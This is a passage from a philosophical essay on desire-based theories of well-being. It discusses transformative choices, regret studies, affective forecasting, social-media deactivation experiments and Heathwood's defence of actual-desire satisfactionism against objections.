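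Harman's girl and Bykvist's bachelor can predict how they will feel, but Paul (2014) argues in *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, that some choices make this impossible. She imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it, and they tell you that they love it and would never go back, but that a human can't understand what it is like. Paul says their enthusiasm seems suspect as a reason to join them, because they now have the preferences that vampires have.

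In such a case, people learn something they could not have learned in any other way, as they do when they first taste durian, and what they care about also changes. Paul thinks having a first child and gaining hearing as an adult are both like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as another example, since it can change a person's plans as well as whom they want to be with. People can't make these choices rationally by imagining what each option would be like for them. Paul proposes that they instead decide whether they want to discover who they will become.

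A diagonalist can reply to her suspicion of the vampires. If you become a vampire, a vampire's attitudes will determine how well your life goes, so your friends' reports are relevant evidence, at least if you resemble them. But the reports do not show that you have any reason now to want to be a vampire. Someone could also give less weight to the unknown experience and ask which option fits the commitments they already have. A woman who has promised to look after her brother, for example, may not need to know what living abroad is like to decide against it.

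Paul accepts that people could set aside their own point of view and go by how others generally respond, but she finds this an unsatisfying way to make such a personal decision. Still, for many medical choices, other people's responses are the best evidence available beforehand.

### What studies of regret have found

Female sterilisation is a useful case because it is usually permanent and researchers have followed women for years afterwards. *Poststerilization Regret* (Hillis et al., 1999) covers 11,232 American women who had the operation between 1978 and 1987, at ages 18 to 44. Interviewers contacted them repeatedly for up to 14 years. The estimated chance that a woman would express regret in at least one interview during that time was 20.3% if she was 30 or younger at the operation and 5.9% if she was older. Among the younger women, those who had never had a child were the least likely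 to express regret, at 6.3%.

Danvers and Evans (2022), in *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, used a national household survey from 2015 to 2019 and found a smaller gap. About 13% of women who had the operation between the ages of 21 and 30 regretted it, compared with about 7% of those who had it later. This does not establish that regret has become rarer, because the older study counted a woman as regretting the operation if she said so at any of several interviews, even if she later changed her mind, while women in the survey were asked only once.

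*Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions* (Becerra Pérez et al., 2016) reviewed 59 studies of regret about health decisions in general. Average regret was about 16 on a scale from 0 to 100. Patients tended to report more regret if their health had turned out badly or if they were anxious.

These figures give a 25-year-old with small children who wants a sterilisation good reason to think about it for longer than a 40-year-old does. They are also some evidence against a doctor's assumption that childless young women are the most likely to regret it. But they don't measure how often the original desire was mistaken. A woman who has the operation at 26 may regret it at 34 because she has remarried and wants a child with her new husband, though she may have known everything relevant at 26 and wanted exactly what she got. Another woman may regret it because she thought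 a surgeon could easily reverse it. A survey that records only whether women regret the operation counts both in the same way. Younger women also have more fertile years ahead in which their circumstances can change, so the difference in regret by age doesn't show that they were worse informed.

The review's regret scale has a related weakness. A patient who took a sensible risk and was unlucky could truthfully agree with one of its five statements, "The choice did me a lot of harm". Low regret scores are also ambiguous. Some patients chose well, while others may have grown attached to the life that followed, as the mother in Harman's example did, or may never have learned what the alternative offered.

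Studies of this kind also cover only one row of Bykvist's grid. They record how women who had the operation compare their lives with the alternative, but not how they would have felt about the alternative if they had lived it. Some of them would have had unwanted pregnancies and might have regretted not having the operation. Comparing them with similar women who considered sterilisation and decided against it would help, though those women probably differ in other ways too.

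### A test for regret

These cases suggest that regret counts against a desire when the regret comes from correcting a belief or an oversight and would survive further correction.

The first condition separates the woman who thought the operation was reversible from the woman who remarried, and Marek's unread report and hidden mine shaft from his freak flood, new tastes and grief. The test includes oversights because people can regret overlooking something they already knew, like the woman who forgot her seasickness when she accepted the yacht trip.

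The second condition is needed because a single true fact can mislead. Marek might learn that the cottage flooded in four of the last ten winters and regret buying it, then learn that the council finished a flood wall last year. The first fact corrected his beliefs and led to his regret, but the second removes it. In practice nobody can be sure that no such fact remains, so the test's verdicts are provisional. They become more secure as people look harder for facts on the other side.

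Harman's cases show that the person must also apply the correction to what they cared about when they had the desire. Otherwise the fourteen-year-old's desire would pass the test because of a love she didn't yet feel, and the sterilised woman's would fail because of a husband she hadn't met. A lack of regret also doesn't show that a desire was sound. Lonnie may feel no regret about the milk only because nobody has told him what it did.

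The test is hardest to apply to the choices Paul discusses. A man who regrets becoming a father has learned what fatherhood is like, and this may have corrected a false picture of it. But fatherhood has also changed what he cares about, and he couldn't have learned what it is like without that change. He can still check particular beliefs, such as how much he expected to sleep or how much help he expected from his family. If he would still have regrets after setting those beliefs aside, he may be unable to tell whether he was mistaken about fatherhood or has become someone it doesn't suit.

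## How well experience brings desires into line with a person's good

When something they wanted leaves them feeling worse, most people want something else next time. Railton thinks this kind of learning tends to bring people's wants closer to what is good for them, often without their noticing. He calls it the wants/interests mechanism, where "interests" are whatever is in fact good for a person. If the mechanism works well, people's actual desires are fairly good evidence of their good, even if wanting something doesn't make it good for them.

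### How Lonnie came to want 7-Up

The simplest way experience shapes desires is through trial and error. A person acts on a want, the result feels good or bad, and they come to associate that feeling with what they did. This association strengthens or weakens the want. Over many rounds, people keep the wants that they can satisfy and that leave them feeling better, and lose the others.

Railton illustrates this with Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who craves milk. Lonnie drinks some and feels worse. Still longing for something familiar, he notices a 7-Up sign at a small shop and drinks two bottles. Within a few hours his mood improves. He drinks several more that night because the taste consoles him, and wakes up feeling much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up, a local lime soda, or even the fizzy mineral water he used to scorn. After enough trips, he wants clear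 drinks when he feels this way and no longer wants milk.

Lonnie never finds out that he was dehydrated. Railton says there is no guarantee that people will understand where their new desires came from, or that those desires will completely match their good. A desire learned this way can easily lead someone wrong in new circumstances. For example, if Lonnie thinks the lime cured him, he may later order a lime milkshake.

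His beliefs about the drink also don't affect whether it helps. Railton compares him with Tad, an equally ill traveller who wants clear liquids from the start and soon recovers, whether he knows about dehydration or is just lucky. Because the feedback comes from the drink's effects, it can correct someone who is sure he already knows what he needs.

Railton extends the idea beyond bodily needs. An undergraduate who believes mathematics suits him may take courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and come to prefer a career in philosophy, which suits him better. But he has to try both subjects to find this out, and most people try only a few of the careers they might have had.

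### Why wants might follow interests, and why they often don't

The main argument for the mechanism is evolutionary. Humans act mostly on wants rather than instincts, so they would not have survived long if they couldn't learn to want what they need, such as nourishing food and the activities and relationships that keep them sane. Humans have also lived in many different environments and keep altering them, so Railton expects their wants to be flexible.

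He claims only a "breezy plausibility" for this argument, and compares it to the argument that human eyes should be able to detect things the size of predators or prey. That expectation is reasonable, but it leaves room for plenty of optical illusions. The argument is much stronger for food than for careers, because people who can't learn to want food will die, whereas people who are bored at work can survive and raise children for decades.

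The flexibility that lets wants adjust also lets them go badly wrong. Railton admits that people's wants may differ from their interests to any degree, and that people often live out a normal life without recognising some of their most basic interests. They may never have the experience that would reveal a mistake, or its bad effects may be so slow or indirect that they don't connect them with the cause. For example, a man who drinks strong coffee every evening may sleep badly for years and think his mattress is the cause.

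Culture makes up for some of these limits, because people can learn from other people's lives as well as their own. Nobody has to find out by trial and error which mushrooms are poisonous. But people can also teach each other to want things that are bad for them. A family that looks down on manual work may pass its contempt on to a son who would have been happy as a carpenter.

Most human evolution took place in circumstances unlike today's, and Railton notes that what people now feel driven to pursue may not be what would give them the most pleasure. He points out that sugar consumption keeps climbing even in societies where people know it is a health hazard. Sugar tastes good immediately, but its harms take years to appear.

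If the mechanism exists, Railton expects several things to be true, other things being equal:

- People will ordinarily judge their own interests better than third parties do.
- They will know more about their interests as they gain experience and general knowledge.
- People with similar personal and social characteristics will tend to have similar values.
- People will agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike and where trial and error works well, as it does with basic motives.

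Railton claims only that these predictions fit widely held views, not that he knows they are correct. Agreement among similar people would be weak evidence for his mechanism, because people who live alike also copy each other's tastes. His predictions about self-knowledge and experience are more promising to test, although most of the relevant studies measure how people feel, which may differ from how well their lives are going.

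### How well people predict their own feelings

Affective forecasting is predicting one's own future feelings. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues have studied people's forecasts about events such as the end of a relationship, a tenure decision, and an election. They found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long such events will affect their feelings, an error known as the impact bias.

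People mispredict how an event will make them feel partly because they think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Their forecasts improved when the researchers first had them consider what else would be on their minds. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will adjust.

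In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argue that the usual method exaggerates the bias. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general" some time after it. Later, they ask people how they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues found that most people mistakenly thought the first question meant how they would feel when thinking about the event.

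Researchers tested how accurately people predict their feelings in a study of 394 American students who had a clear favourite in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, half the students predicted how happy they would feel in general if a given candidate won, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. In the days after Barack Obama's victory, the researchers asked some students in each half about their feelings in general and others about their feelings towards the result. Students who both predicted and reported their feelings about the result were accurate, while those who both predicted and reported their general feelings overestimated how much the result would affect them.

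Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* that Levine's team's review of earlier research had left out contrary studies and misclassified others. The dispute partly concerns seven studies in which people reported their feelings about an event immediately. Levine's team found no average bias in them (−0.01 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary). After recoding some of the studies, Wilson and Gilbert put the bias at 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed ones. Seven studies are too few to settle the matter when the result depends so heavily on how each one is classified.

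A new experiment in Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, is more informative. One group read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Three other groups read the article and rated how bad they felt, on a nine-point scale, at different moments:

| Group | People | Average rating |
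|---|---|---|
| Predicted their feelings from the summary | 94 | 4.92 |
| Rated their feelings immediately after the article | 93 | 4.33 |
| Answered questions about the writing first | 92 | 3.41 |
| Watched a neutral two-minute video first | 86 | 2.93 |

The gap between the predictions and the immediate ratings was not statistically significant, though a small bias could easily go undetected in groups of this size. The predictions were clearly too high for the people who had watched the video, by about one standard deviation. People seem able to predict fairly well how something will feel while they are attending to it, but not how soon they will be attending to something else.

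A desire can go wrong in the same way. Marek may be right about how he will feel when he looks at the river from his cottage, but badly overestimate how much of the week he will spend looking at it. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* points out that this pattern has exceptions, since people sometimes underestimate their future feelings.

People mostly err in predicting how strong a feeling will be, not whether it will be pleasant. According to *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, they can usually tell in advance whether they will like eating sushi. But misjudging the strength of a feeling can still lead to a bad decision when choosing one thing means giving up another. *Using emotion to guide decisions* notes that people overestimate how happy a higher income will make them. Someone who gives up evenings with friends to earn more may enjoy the money, but less than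 they would have enjoyed the evenings.

Experience helps less than Railton's prediction suggests. *Time heals all wounds?* summarises research in which people kept overestimating how much events would affect them, even after similar events had affected them less than they expected. One explanation is that they remember the extreme occasions best, so a fan who has watched hundreds of matches may base his forecast on the two or three that ruined his week. This doesn't refute the wants/interests mechanism, because Lonnie's wants change through association, not through predictions about how a drink will make him feel. But the research does suggest that experience is less useful when people decide by imagining an outcome, as they usually do before marrying or moving abroad.

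Other people can also be better placed to judge. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a man. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they had seen his photograph and profile. Railton can accept this, because he claims only that people judge their own interests better than others do when other things are equal, and here they weren't, since the other woman had already met the man. But the advantage of knowing oneself can't be very large if one stranger's experience is enough to outweigh it.

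### Wanting without liking

Experience can correct a desire only if disappointing results weaken it. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has found that a desire can persist despite such results, because wanting something and enjoying it depend on partly separate brain systems.

Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, so Berridge uses these reactions as a measure of liking. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips when sugar reached their tongues. Mice with a genetic change that raised their dopamine levels pursued a sweet reward more eagerly than ordinary mice but gave no sign of enjoying it more.

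Berridge and Terry Robinson used this distinction to explain addiction. On their account, repeated drug use can sensitise the system for wanting. The sight of a needle or a familiar street corner can then trigger a stronger craving, even though the drug gives no more pleasure than before and perhaps less. If Lonnie's drinks had worked like this, each bottle could have made him want the next one more, even though it disappointed him.

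The experiments show that wanting and liking can occur separately, but not how often they do. In ordinary life they usually occur together. A rat's lip-licking is also only indirect evidence of pleasure. Heathwood might disregard some of what Berridge calls wanting, because he counts only desires that involve genuine attraction as relevant to a person's good.

### Paying people to leave social media

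Social media experiments come closer to testing whether experience changes desires. Participants try an alternative to something they do every day, and researchers then measure whether they still want the everyday activity as much.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users in autumn 2018 and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. After the researchers adjusted the sample to resemble American users in general, the median was $100. They then randomly assigned the 61% of participants who would accept less than $102 either to deactivate for $102 or to carry on as usual.

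Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, and also more time watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the control group, on a combined survey measure that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. The feelings they reported in reply to daily text messages also improved, but not by a statistically significant amount. About 80% agreed that the break had been good for them.

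The researchers also asked people, before the break and again at its end, how much they would charge to spend the following four weeks without Facebook. Taking the break lowered this price by up to 14% relative to the control group. Several weeks later, people who had taken the break were using the Facebook app about 22% less than the control group, and one in twenty still had their accounts deactivated after nine weeks.

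The users' desires therefore shifted in the direction Railton would expect if these users were slightly better off without Facebook. They had not learned this from daily use, probably because they had nothing to compare it with. People generally have to stop a daily habit to find out what it does to them, and they may have little reason to stop until someone pays them.

Habit could also explain the shift. If using Facebook is a habit, a month away from it may weaken the desire whether or not the person is better off. Allcott and colleagues say the later fall in use is consistent with both habit and people learning that they enjoyed life without Facebook more than they had expected.

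A much larger experiment found smaller benefits. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered about a quarter of the participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups later reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

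Leaving Facebook improved these feelings by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved them by 0.041, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. Women aged 18 to 24 seemed to benefit most from leaving Instagram, with a gain of 0.111, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirming.

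Phone records from some participants indicated that about three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The experiment therefore shows more about replacing one app with others than about using a phone less.

Effects this small don't show that most people who want to use Facebook are making a mistake. Someone might reasonably accept a slightly lower mood to follow the news, and the people who left in 2018 did know less about it afterward. Both experiments also asked individuals to leave while most of their friends stayed. A woman may be right to want an account as long as her friends organise everything on Facebook, even if all of them would be better off leaving together.

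### Happiness as a measure of a person's good

These studies judge desires mostly by how people feel, which only a hedonist can accept as a direct measure of how well someone's life is going. In the 2018 experiment, the same group that felt better without Facebook and said that leaving had been good for them still wanted a fair amount of money to stay away. Allcott and colleagues are unsure whether to give priority to what people report feeling or to the prices they ask. Happiness surveys may leave out things that people care about, while other studies have found that the prices people put on things are easy to manipulate.

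A desire theorist would go further and say that someone who wants above all to understand politics may be better off after a month of alarming news, even if her anxiety score rises, because she got what she wanted. The deceived businessman, whose family secretly hates him, would score very well on almost any survey.

Railton expects feeling well to correlate with getting what is good for one, but he does not equate the two. Yet his mechanism can adjust desires only in response to results that people experience, consciously or not. The businessman's life satisfies him year after year, so nothing in his experience prompts him to look for people who actually like him.

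### Where experience is a good teacher

Desires are most dependable where people choose often, feel the result soon and can easily try something else. If Ana wants the soup she had at a café last week, that is good evidence that she will enjoy it again, though not that it is good for her heart. Her desires are similarly dependable when she chooses a chair to sit in or friends to spend an evening with.

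People have far less practice with choices they make only once or twice in a lifetime, and the results may come too late to help them. A woman who discovers at seventy that she should have saved more can't change what she wanted at thirty, although she can warn her daughter. The warning will help only if her daughter's needs turn out to be similar.

Practice and quick results also help less when a product is designed to keep people wanting it. The makers of a phone game can test thousands of small changes and keep those that bring players back. This process selects for how often people play rather than how satisfied they are afterwards. A man who opens the game forty times a day has had plenty of practice, yet his urge to open it again is poor evidence that he will be glad he did. He would learn more by deleting it for a month and then deciding whether he wants it back.

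## The defence of actual desires

A man who opens a phone game forty times a day gets what he wants forty times, even if he regrets it by evening. Actualism counts all forty as good for him, and many philosophers think cases like this refute it. Heathwood lists nine who have endorsed the objection, including James Griffin, who called it overwhelming. Heathwood replied in 2005 that people who make the objection confuse two ways in which getting something can be bad for a person.

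### The argument from defective desires

Heathwood calls a desire defective if satisfying it does not make the person better off. The objection then runs:

1. Some desires are defective.
2. If actualism is true, no desires are defective.
3. So actualism is not true.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an actualist has to reject one of them. Which one depends on what "better off" means.

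Something is intrinsically bad for a person if it is bad for them apart from its effects. Heathwood tests for this by comparing two lives that are exactly alike except that only one contains the thing. Something is bad all things considered if the person's life would be worse with it than without it, counting all its effects. Having a tooth drilled may be intrinsically bad but good all things considered.

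Heathwood thinks the argument seems strong only because people accept each premise in a different sense of "defective desire". If a defective desire is one that it is bad, all things considered, to satisfy, then premise 1 is true, because there are plainly many such desires. But premise 2 is then false, because actualism allows that satisfying one desire can be bad overall when it frustrates many others. If a defective desire is instead one whose satisfaction has no value in itself, then premise 2 is true, because actualism implies that satisfying any intrinsic desire is good in itself, but Heathwood denies premise 1.

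### The polluted river

Heathwood takes his main example from Thomas Carson. A thirsty person wants to drink from a river, unaware that the water is polluted and will make them sick. Suppose that quenching the thirst is worth +10 and leaving it unquenched is worth −10. The illness would frustrate other desires, such as wanting to sleep and keep food down, for a total of −40. The two possible lives are otherwise the same.

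| | Drinks | Goes thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Thirst | +10 | −10 |
| Illness | −40 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−30** | **−10** |
| Total if both lives end before the illness | +10 | −10 |

Drinking leaves the person 20 points worse off, so actualism implies that it is a mistake, and we don't need to ask what a better-informed person would want. The result depends on how bad the illness is. If the illness alone made the person less than 20 points worse off, drinking would be better on balance. This seems right, since a very thirsty person might sensibly accept a mild stomach ache.

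The last row is Heathwood's test for whether the drink was bad in itself. He imagines both lives ending a few minutes after the choice, before any illness sets in, so that the person who didn't drink dies thirsty and the one who did dies refreshed. He expects readers to agree that the life with the drink is better, and concludes that quenching the thirst was good in itself and bad only in its effects.

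Most people would probably agree, but the comparison does not favour actualism over its rivals. The person who drinks also enjoys the water, so a hedonist would rank the two short lives the same way. An ideal adviser who knew that death was minutes away would also recommend drinking.

The river is also an easy case for the actualist because the person is ignorant only about the means. Their intrinsic desire is to quench their thirst, and they would still have that desire after reading a report on the water, but would look for a different drink. So the case shows that an actualist can condemn a choice made in ignorance, but not how an actualist can deal with an intrinsic desire that would disappear if the person knew more.

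### The dentist

Some people know exactly what will happen and still want the wrong thing. Heathwood imagines needing dental work that involves drilling. He knows that going to the dentist is in his long-term interest, but he does not want to go.

He treats this case the same way. Staying at home satisfies the patient's desire to avoid the drill, but the toothaches that follow frustrate many more of his desires, including the desire to eat his favourite foods. Staying at home is therefore bad for him all things considered. But if the patient were going to die straight after the appointment whether or not he went, he would be better off spending his last minutes on something he enjoyed.

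More information would not help this patient, so a theorist who idealises desires needs a second requirement, such as freedom from weakness of will. The actualist can explain both mistakes with the same calculation.

### Desires that seem bad in themselves

People criticise some desires for reasons other than their harmful effects. Heathwood imagines that he loves Muzak, the bland music played in shops and lifts, while his twin loves Mozart. He may well get less out of life than his twin, because Muzak soon bores people and rarely excites strong desire. But if they spend an hour in a waiting room, each hearing the music he loves, and they want and enjoy it equally, Heathwood sees no reason to think that his poorer taste makes him worse off.

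Heathwood says something similar about a terrorist who wants above all to see children suffer, and succeeds. Actualism implies that this man's life is going well for him. Heathwood accepts this and thinks it explains part of people's outrage, since it is unjust for someone so wicked to be doing well. The reply is fair, but readers who think cruelty ruins the cruel person's life will not share the intuition it relies on.

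The hardest desire of this kind to account for is the desire to be badly off. Someone who feels guilty might take a dull, exhausting job in order to suffer. Heathwood counts the satisfaction of this desire as good in itself. But the boredom and exhaustion frustrate the person's other desires all day, and these frustrations must outweigh that good, or the person would not be badly off.

That leads to a paradox. Suppose the person has two frustrated desires of intensity 3, for a total of −6, and also wants, with intensity 10, to have a negative total at that moment. If the total is −6, this desire is satisfied, which raises the total to +4. But a positive total frustrates the desire, which lowers the total to −16 and so satisfies the desire again. Heathwood does not solve the paradox, but he points out that a similar one arises for desire itself, whatever one thinks about well-being, because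 a person's only desire might be that none of their desires be satisfied. He expects a solution to one paradox to solve the other.

### Dead Sea apples

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people are often disappointed when they get what they most want. He called such things "Dead Sea apples", after a legendary fruit that turns to ash when picked. He thought a person's good should be judged instead by what they would want if they could foresee what getting it would be like.

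Heathwood's solution is to require that people still want a thing while they are getting it, a condition he calls concurrence. Suppose a lawyer wants to become a partner in her firm, with an intensity of 5, and waits ten years. When she succeeds, she feels nothing and no longer wants the partnership, so it scores 0 from then on. We can reach this result without asking what she would want if she were better informed.

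Becoming a partner still does her some good on this theory, because it ends a frustrated longing that was making her 5 points worse off each year. This is less odd than it sounds, since people sometimes need to get a thing to stop wanting it. But she would have been 50 points better off if she had lost interest ten years earlier.

Heathwood thinks that desires created by advertising are typically like this. If a buyer stays pleased with a gadget but can't afford it, the purchase may still be bad for them all things considered.

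Some actualists think that concurrence dismisses too much of what matters to people. The lawyer may have spent those ten years happily looking forward to the partnership, and it seems harsh to say that something she cared about so much was never part of her good. These actualists can say that the partnership was good for her while she wanted it and stopped being good when she lost interest. They can still criticise the desire because it rested on a false idea of what partners do and was likely to end in disappointment. But Heathwood can account for much of this differently. If she wanted to be working towards something, she was getting what she wanted throughout those ten years, whatever the partnership turned out to be worth.

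### Mistakes that nobody discovers

Concurrence doesn't help with Clara if she never finds out that her learned society now sells fellowships, and goes on wanting the letters after her name for their own sake until she dies. If the intensity of this desire is 6, the simplest actualist theory gives her +6 for having the letters and −6 for lacking them. In the river case the later illness reduces the total, but nothing similar happens to Clara.

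Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends the view that actual desires determine well-being, against what he describes as a consensus in favour of informed desires. He argues, in part, that this view has a principled way of dealing with false beliefs. Someone who is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin, wants a drink and doesn't want petrol for its own sake. Drinking the petrol won't satisfy their desire.

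An actualist could try to treat Clara in the same way. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses Donald Hubin's view that when people are disappointed to get what they thought they wanted, their disappointment is a sign that they never intrinsically desired it. Clara would be bitterly disappointed if she learned the truth, which supports the suggestion that what she really wants is the esteem of scholars.

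But disappointment isn't a reliable sign, since it can also come from a change in what people want. If an actualist insists that Clara's real desires are the ones she would keep if she knew the truth, actualism becomes hard to distinguish from idealising, the view it opposes. Sobel thinks Hubin's approach may fit people's judgements about cases as well as idealising does, and this similarity may explain why.

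Murphy also argues that a desire doesn't lose its weight merely because a false belief caused it, and he seems right. A woman who took up astronomy as a child because she thought shooting stars were messages from her dead grandfather may still love it long after giving up that belief. Clara's desire, however, still depends on a false belief.

The actualist has a better reply, which appeals to Clara's other desires. Most people want not to be fooled, and on a desire theory that desire can be frustrated without their knowing. If Clara wants, with an intensity of 9, not to be taken in by a sham honour, then accepting the fellowship scores +6 for the letters and −9 for the deception, a total of −3. Refusing it scores −6 and +9, a total of +3. Actualism therefore implies that the fellowship is bad for her overall, even if she never finds out about the deception.

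This reply works only if she has that further desire and it is stronger than her desire for the letters. On Heathwood's theory, someone who adored the letters and didn't care about being fooled would be better off with them. Sobel would object that such a desire is really for the option "as it is falsely imagined to be". The two sides have different intuitions about this very unusual person, and neither has a decisive argument.

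### The pineapple

Actualism can seem to leave out some things that are good for a person, as well as to include some that are not. Sobel imagines that he would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and has no desire to. Eating it would surely benefit him anyway.

Actualists reply that their theory scores each snack by the desires a person would actually have while eating it. Suppose someone wants crisps with an intensity of 3, but would want the taste of pineapple with an intensity of 8 once it was in his mouth. The crisps then score +3 for him and the pineapple +8.

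Heathwood calls this kind of reply an appeal to future desires, and he shows in his 2019 paper why actualists need it. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and you divert it onto yourself. You did what you most wanted to do, but dying was not the best thing for you. An actualist can explain this by adding up the satisfactions each outcome would contain, because if you die, you lose all those you would have had later. So what is best for a person need not be what they now want most.

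In *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019), Eden Lin also argues against idealising. He designed his theory, Same World Subjectivism, to meet the reasons Railton and Sobel give for turning to idealised desires. If he is right, a subjectivist can accept what is persuasive in those reasons and still rely on people's actual attitudes.

The answer about pineapple assumes that people who love a taste also want it while they are tasting it. Berridge's rats still seemed to enjoy sugar after they had stopped seeking food, which suggests that enjoyment can occur without wanting. But the rats had mainly lost the drive to pursue food, and by wanting Heathwood means being attracted to something. He thinks that being attracted to something while believing that one has it is enough for taking pleasure in it. On that view, loving a taste involves being drawn to it, even without a drive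 to get more. This brings his theory close to hedonism in such cases, so the pineapple example does little to show that desire, rather than pleasure, is what matters.

### Parfit's addict

Counting future desires brings back the problem of Parfit's addictive drug, because it seems to make each morning's dose a benefit. Parfit's remedy was to count only desires about one's life as a whole. Heathwood notes that this brings back the trolley problem, because the life you prefer as a whole might be the one in which you die saving five people.

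He set the drug example aside in 2005 and returned to it in 2019, using his distinction between being disposed to pursue something and being genuinely attracted to it. He compares the addict to Warren Quinn's example of a man in a peculiar state that makes him turn on every radio he sees. The man has no enthusiasm for this and gets nothing out of it. Some real addicts also take their drug with no pleasure in the prospect. If only genuine attraction counts, each morning's dose has no value for such an addict, and this solves the puzzle.

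Heathwood thinks that if the addict does find the drug attractive, it would be a benefit, like a new food or hobby that someone comes to love. Real addictions damage people's health, work and relationships, but Parfit removes these harms from his example. Heathwood may not even need this second answer, because Parfit says that the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful. If Heathwood is right that people take pleasure in having what attracts them, someone who gets no pleasure from the drug can't be attracted to it while taking it.

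The same distinction explains why giving up smoking is so unpleasant. Heathwood describes a smoker who resists intense cravings for a month. In the behavioural sense, not smoking is what he most wants at every moment, and he gets it, so a theory that counted such desires would imply that he had a good month. He would say that it was awful. Heathwood's theory implies the same, because the smoker's cravings, unlike his resolution, were genuine attractions.

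Suppose the smoker dies of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month. Giving up did him no good. A theorist who idealises desires can explain this: the smoker wouldn't have wanted to stop if he had known he was about to die. Heathwood reaches the same conclusion from the cravings the man actually had.

Restricting the theory to genuine attraction creates a problem. Heathwood concludes that winning at chess couldn't benefit a being that has goals but finds nothing attractive, any more than it benefited Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. This is easy to accept about Deep Blue, but harder to accept about a severely depressed father who feels no enthusiasm for anything but keeps working so that his daughter can go to university. When she gets a place, something good seems to have happened for him. Heathwood could reply that few depressed people find nothing at all attractive, and that the father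 would certainly hate it if she failed.

Even without addiction, it can seem wrong to treat a new desire as a full replacement for an old one. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, calls this the problem of prudential neutrality. Desire theories seem to imply that people do equally well whether they satisfy a desire they already have or replace it with an equally strong one and satisfy that. Ana's desire to play in her quartet has an intensity of 6. If a pill replaced it with an equally strong desire to play online chess, satisfying the new desire would also count as +6 for her. Yet she would probably feel that the pill had taken something from her. The problem remains even if Ana knows everything about chess, the quartet and the pill, so theorists who idealise desires need an answer too.

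### People who have learned to want little

Critics of desire theories often point to adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what they can get. For example, Rosa grew up in a place where girls don't go to school. She has never wanted to learn to read, and wants only to run her house well, with an intensity of 4. She runs it well, so her welfare is +4 on the theory. The critics say this overvalues her contentment, and many subjectivists respond by counting what she would want if she were better informed or had grown up with more freedom.

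Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that such cases count against idealising. He thinks it is a mistake to use an idealised condition to erase or replace the attitudes of people in Rosa's position. He also argues that a theory of actual attitudes can explain why their well-being need not be limited to satisfying those attitudes.

Future desires could provide such an explanation. If Rosa went to school, she might come to want to read novels and run a business. If she could satisfy these new desires for a further +10 and still run her house as she likes, her total would be +14, so school would be good for her even though she doesn't want to go. Her desire for a well-run house counts whether or not she goes to school. A charity that treated that desire as a mere symptom of oppression, and closed her kitchen to get her into a classroom, would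 take away something that is good for her now.

Actualism's answer is harder to accept when no school is available. Rosa's sister Elena also runs her house well, but she longs to read with an intensity of 6, so her total is 4 − 6 = −2. On this theory, Rosa is better off than Elena because she has learned not to want what she can't have. It also follows that a visitor who inspired Rosa to want an education, then left without providing one, would have made her worse off.

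The visitor may have done Rosa a disservice, but the comparison between the sisters is harder to accept as a measure of how much each has lost. An actualist can say that both have suffered an injustice, whatever their scores, and that Rosa has missed the chance of a better life. This will not satisfy a critic who thinks that being unable to read is bad for Rosa in itself, and it may not satisfy an idealiser if a better-informed Rosa would want to read. Actualism explains well why building the school would be good, but it explains less well what is wrong with Rosa's life without it.

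### How much actualists concede

None of these replies requires an actualist to trust what people want at the moment of choice. If someone by the river knows only that they are very thirsty, their thirst is a poor guide to what would be best for them, as Heathwood's own sum shows. To choose well, they need to know what is in the water and how much they would mind being ill. An ideal adviser would use the same facts.

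Heathwood can accept much of Railton's argument, including that wanting something isn't enough to make it good for a person all things considered, and that people often have reason to wish they had never sought what they wanted. He rejects the further claim that satisfying a desire can be good for a person in any way only if they would still have that desire when better informed. In his view, a person's good depends on the desires they have over their whole life, including uninformed ones, whether or not a better-informed version of the person would approve of those desires.

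He says in the 2005 paper that the simplest version of actualism is probably false, because it counts desires about remote matters. In Parfit's best-known example, you meet a sick stranger on a train, hope that he recovers and never hear of him again. If the stranger recovers, the theory implies that your life has gone better, which is hard to believe. But this objection doesn't depend on ignorance about what one wants, since you may have understood the stranger's illness perfectly.

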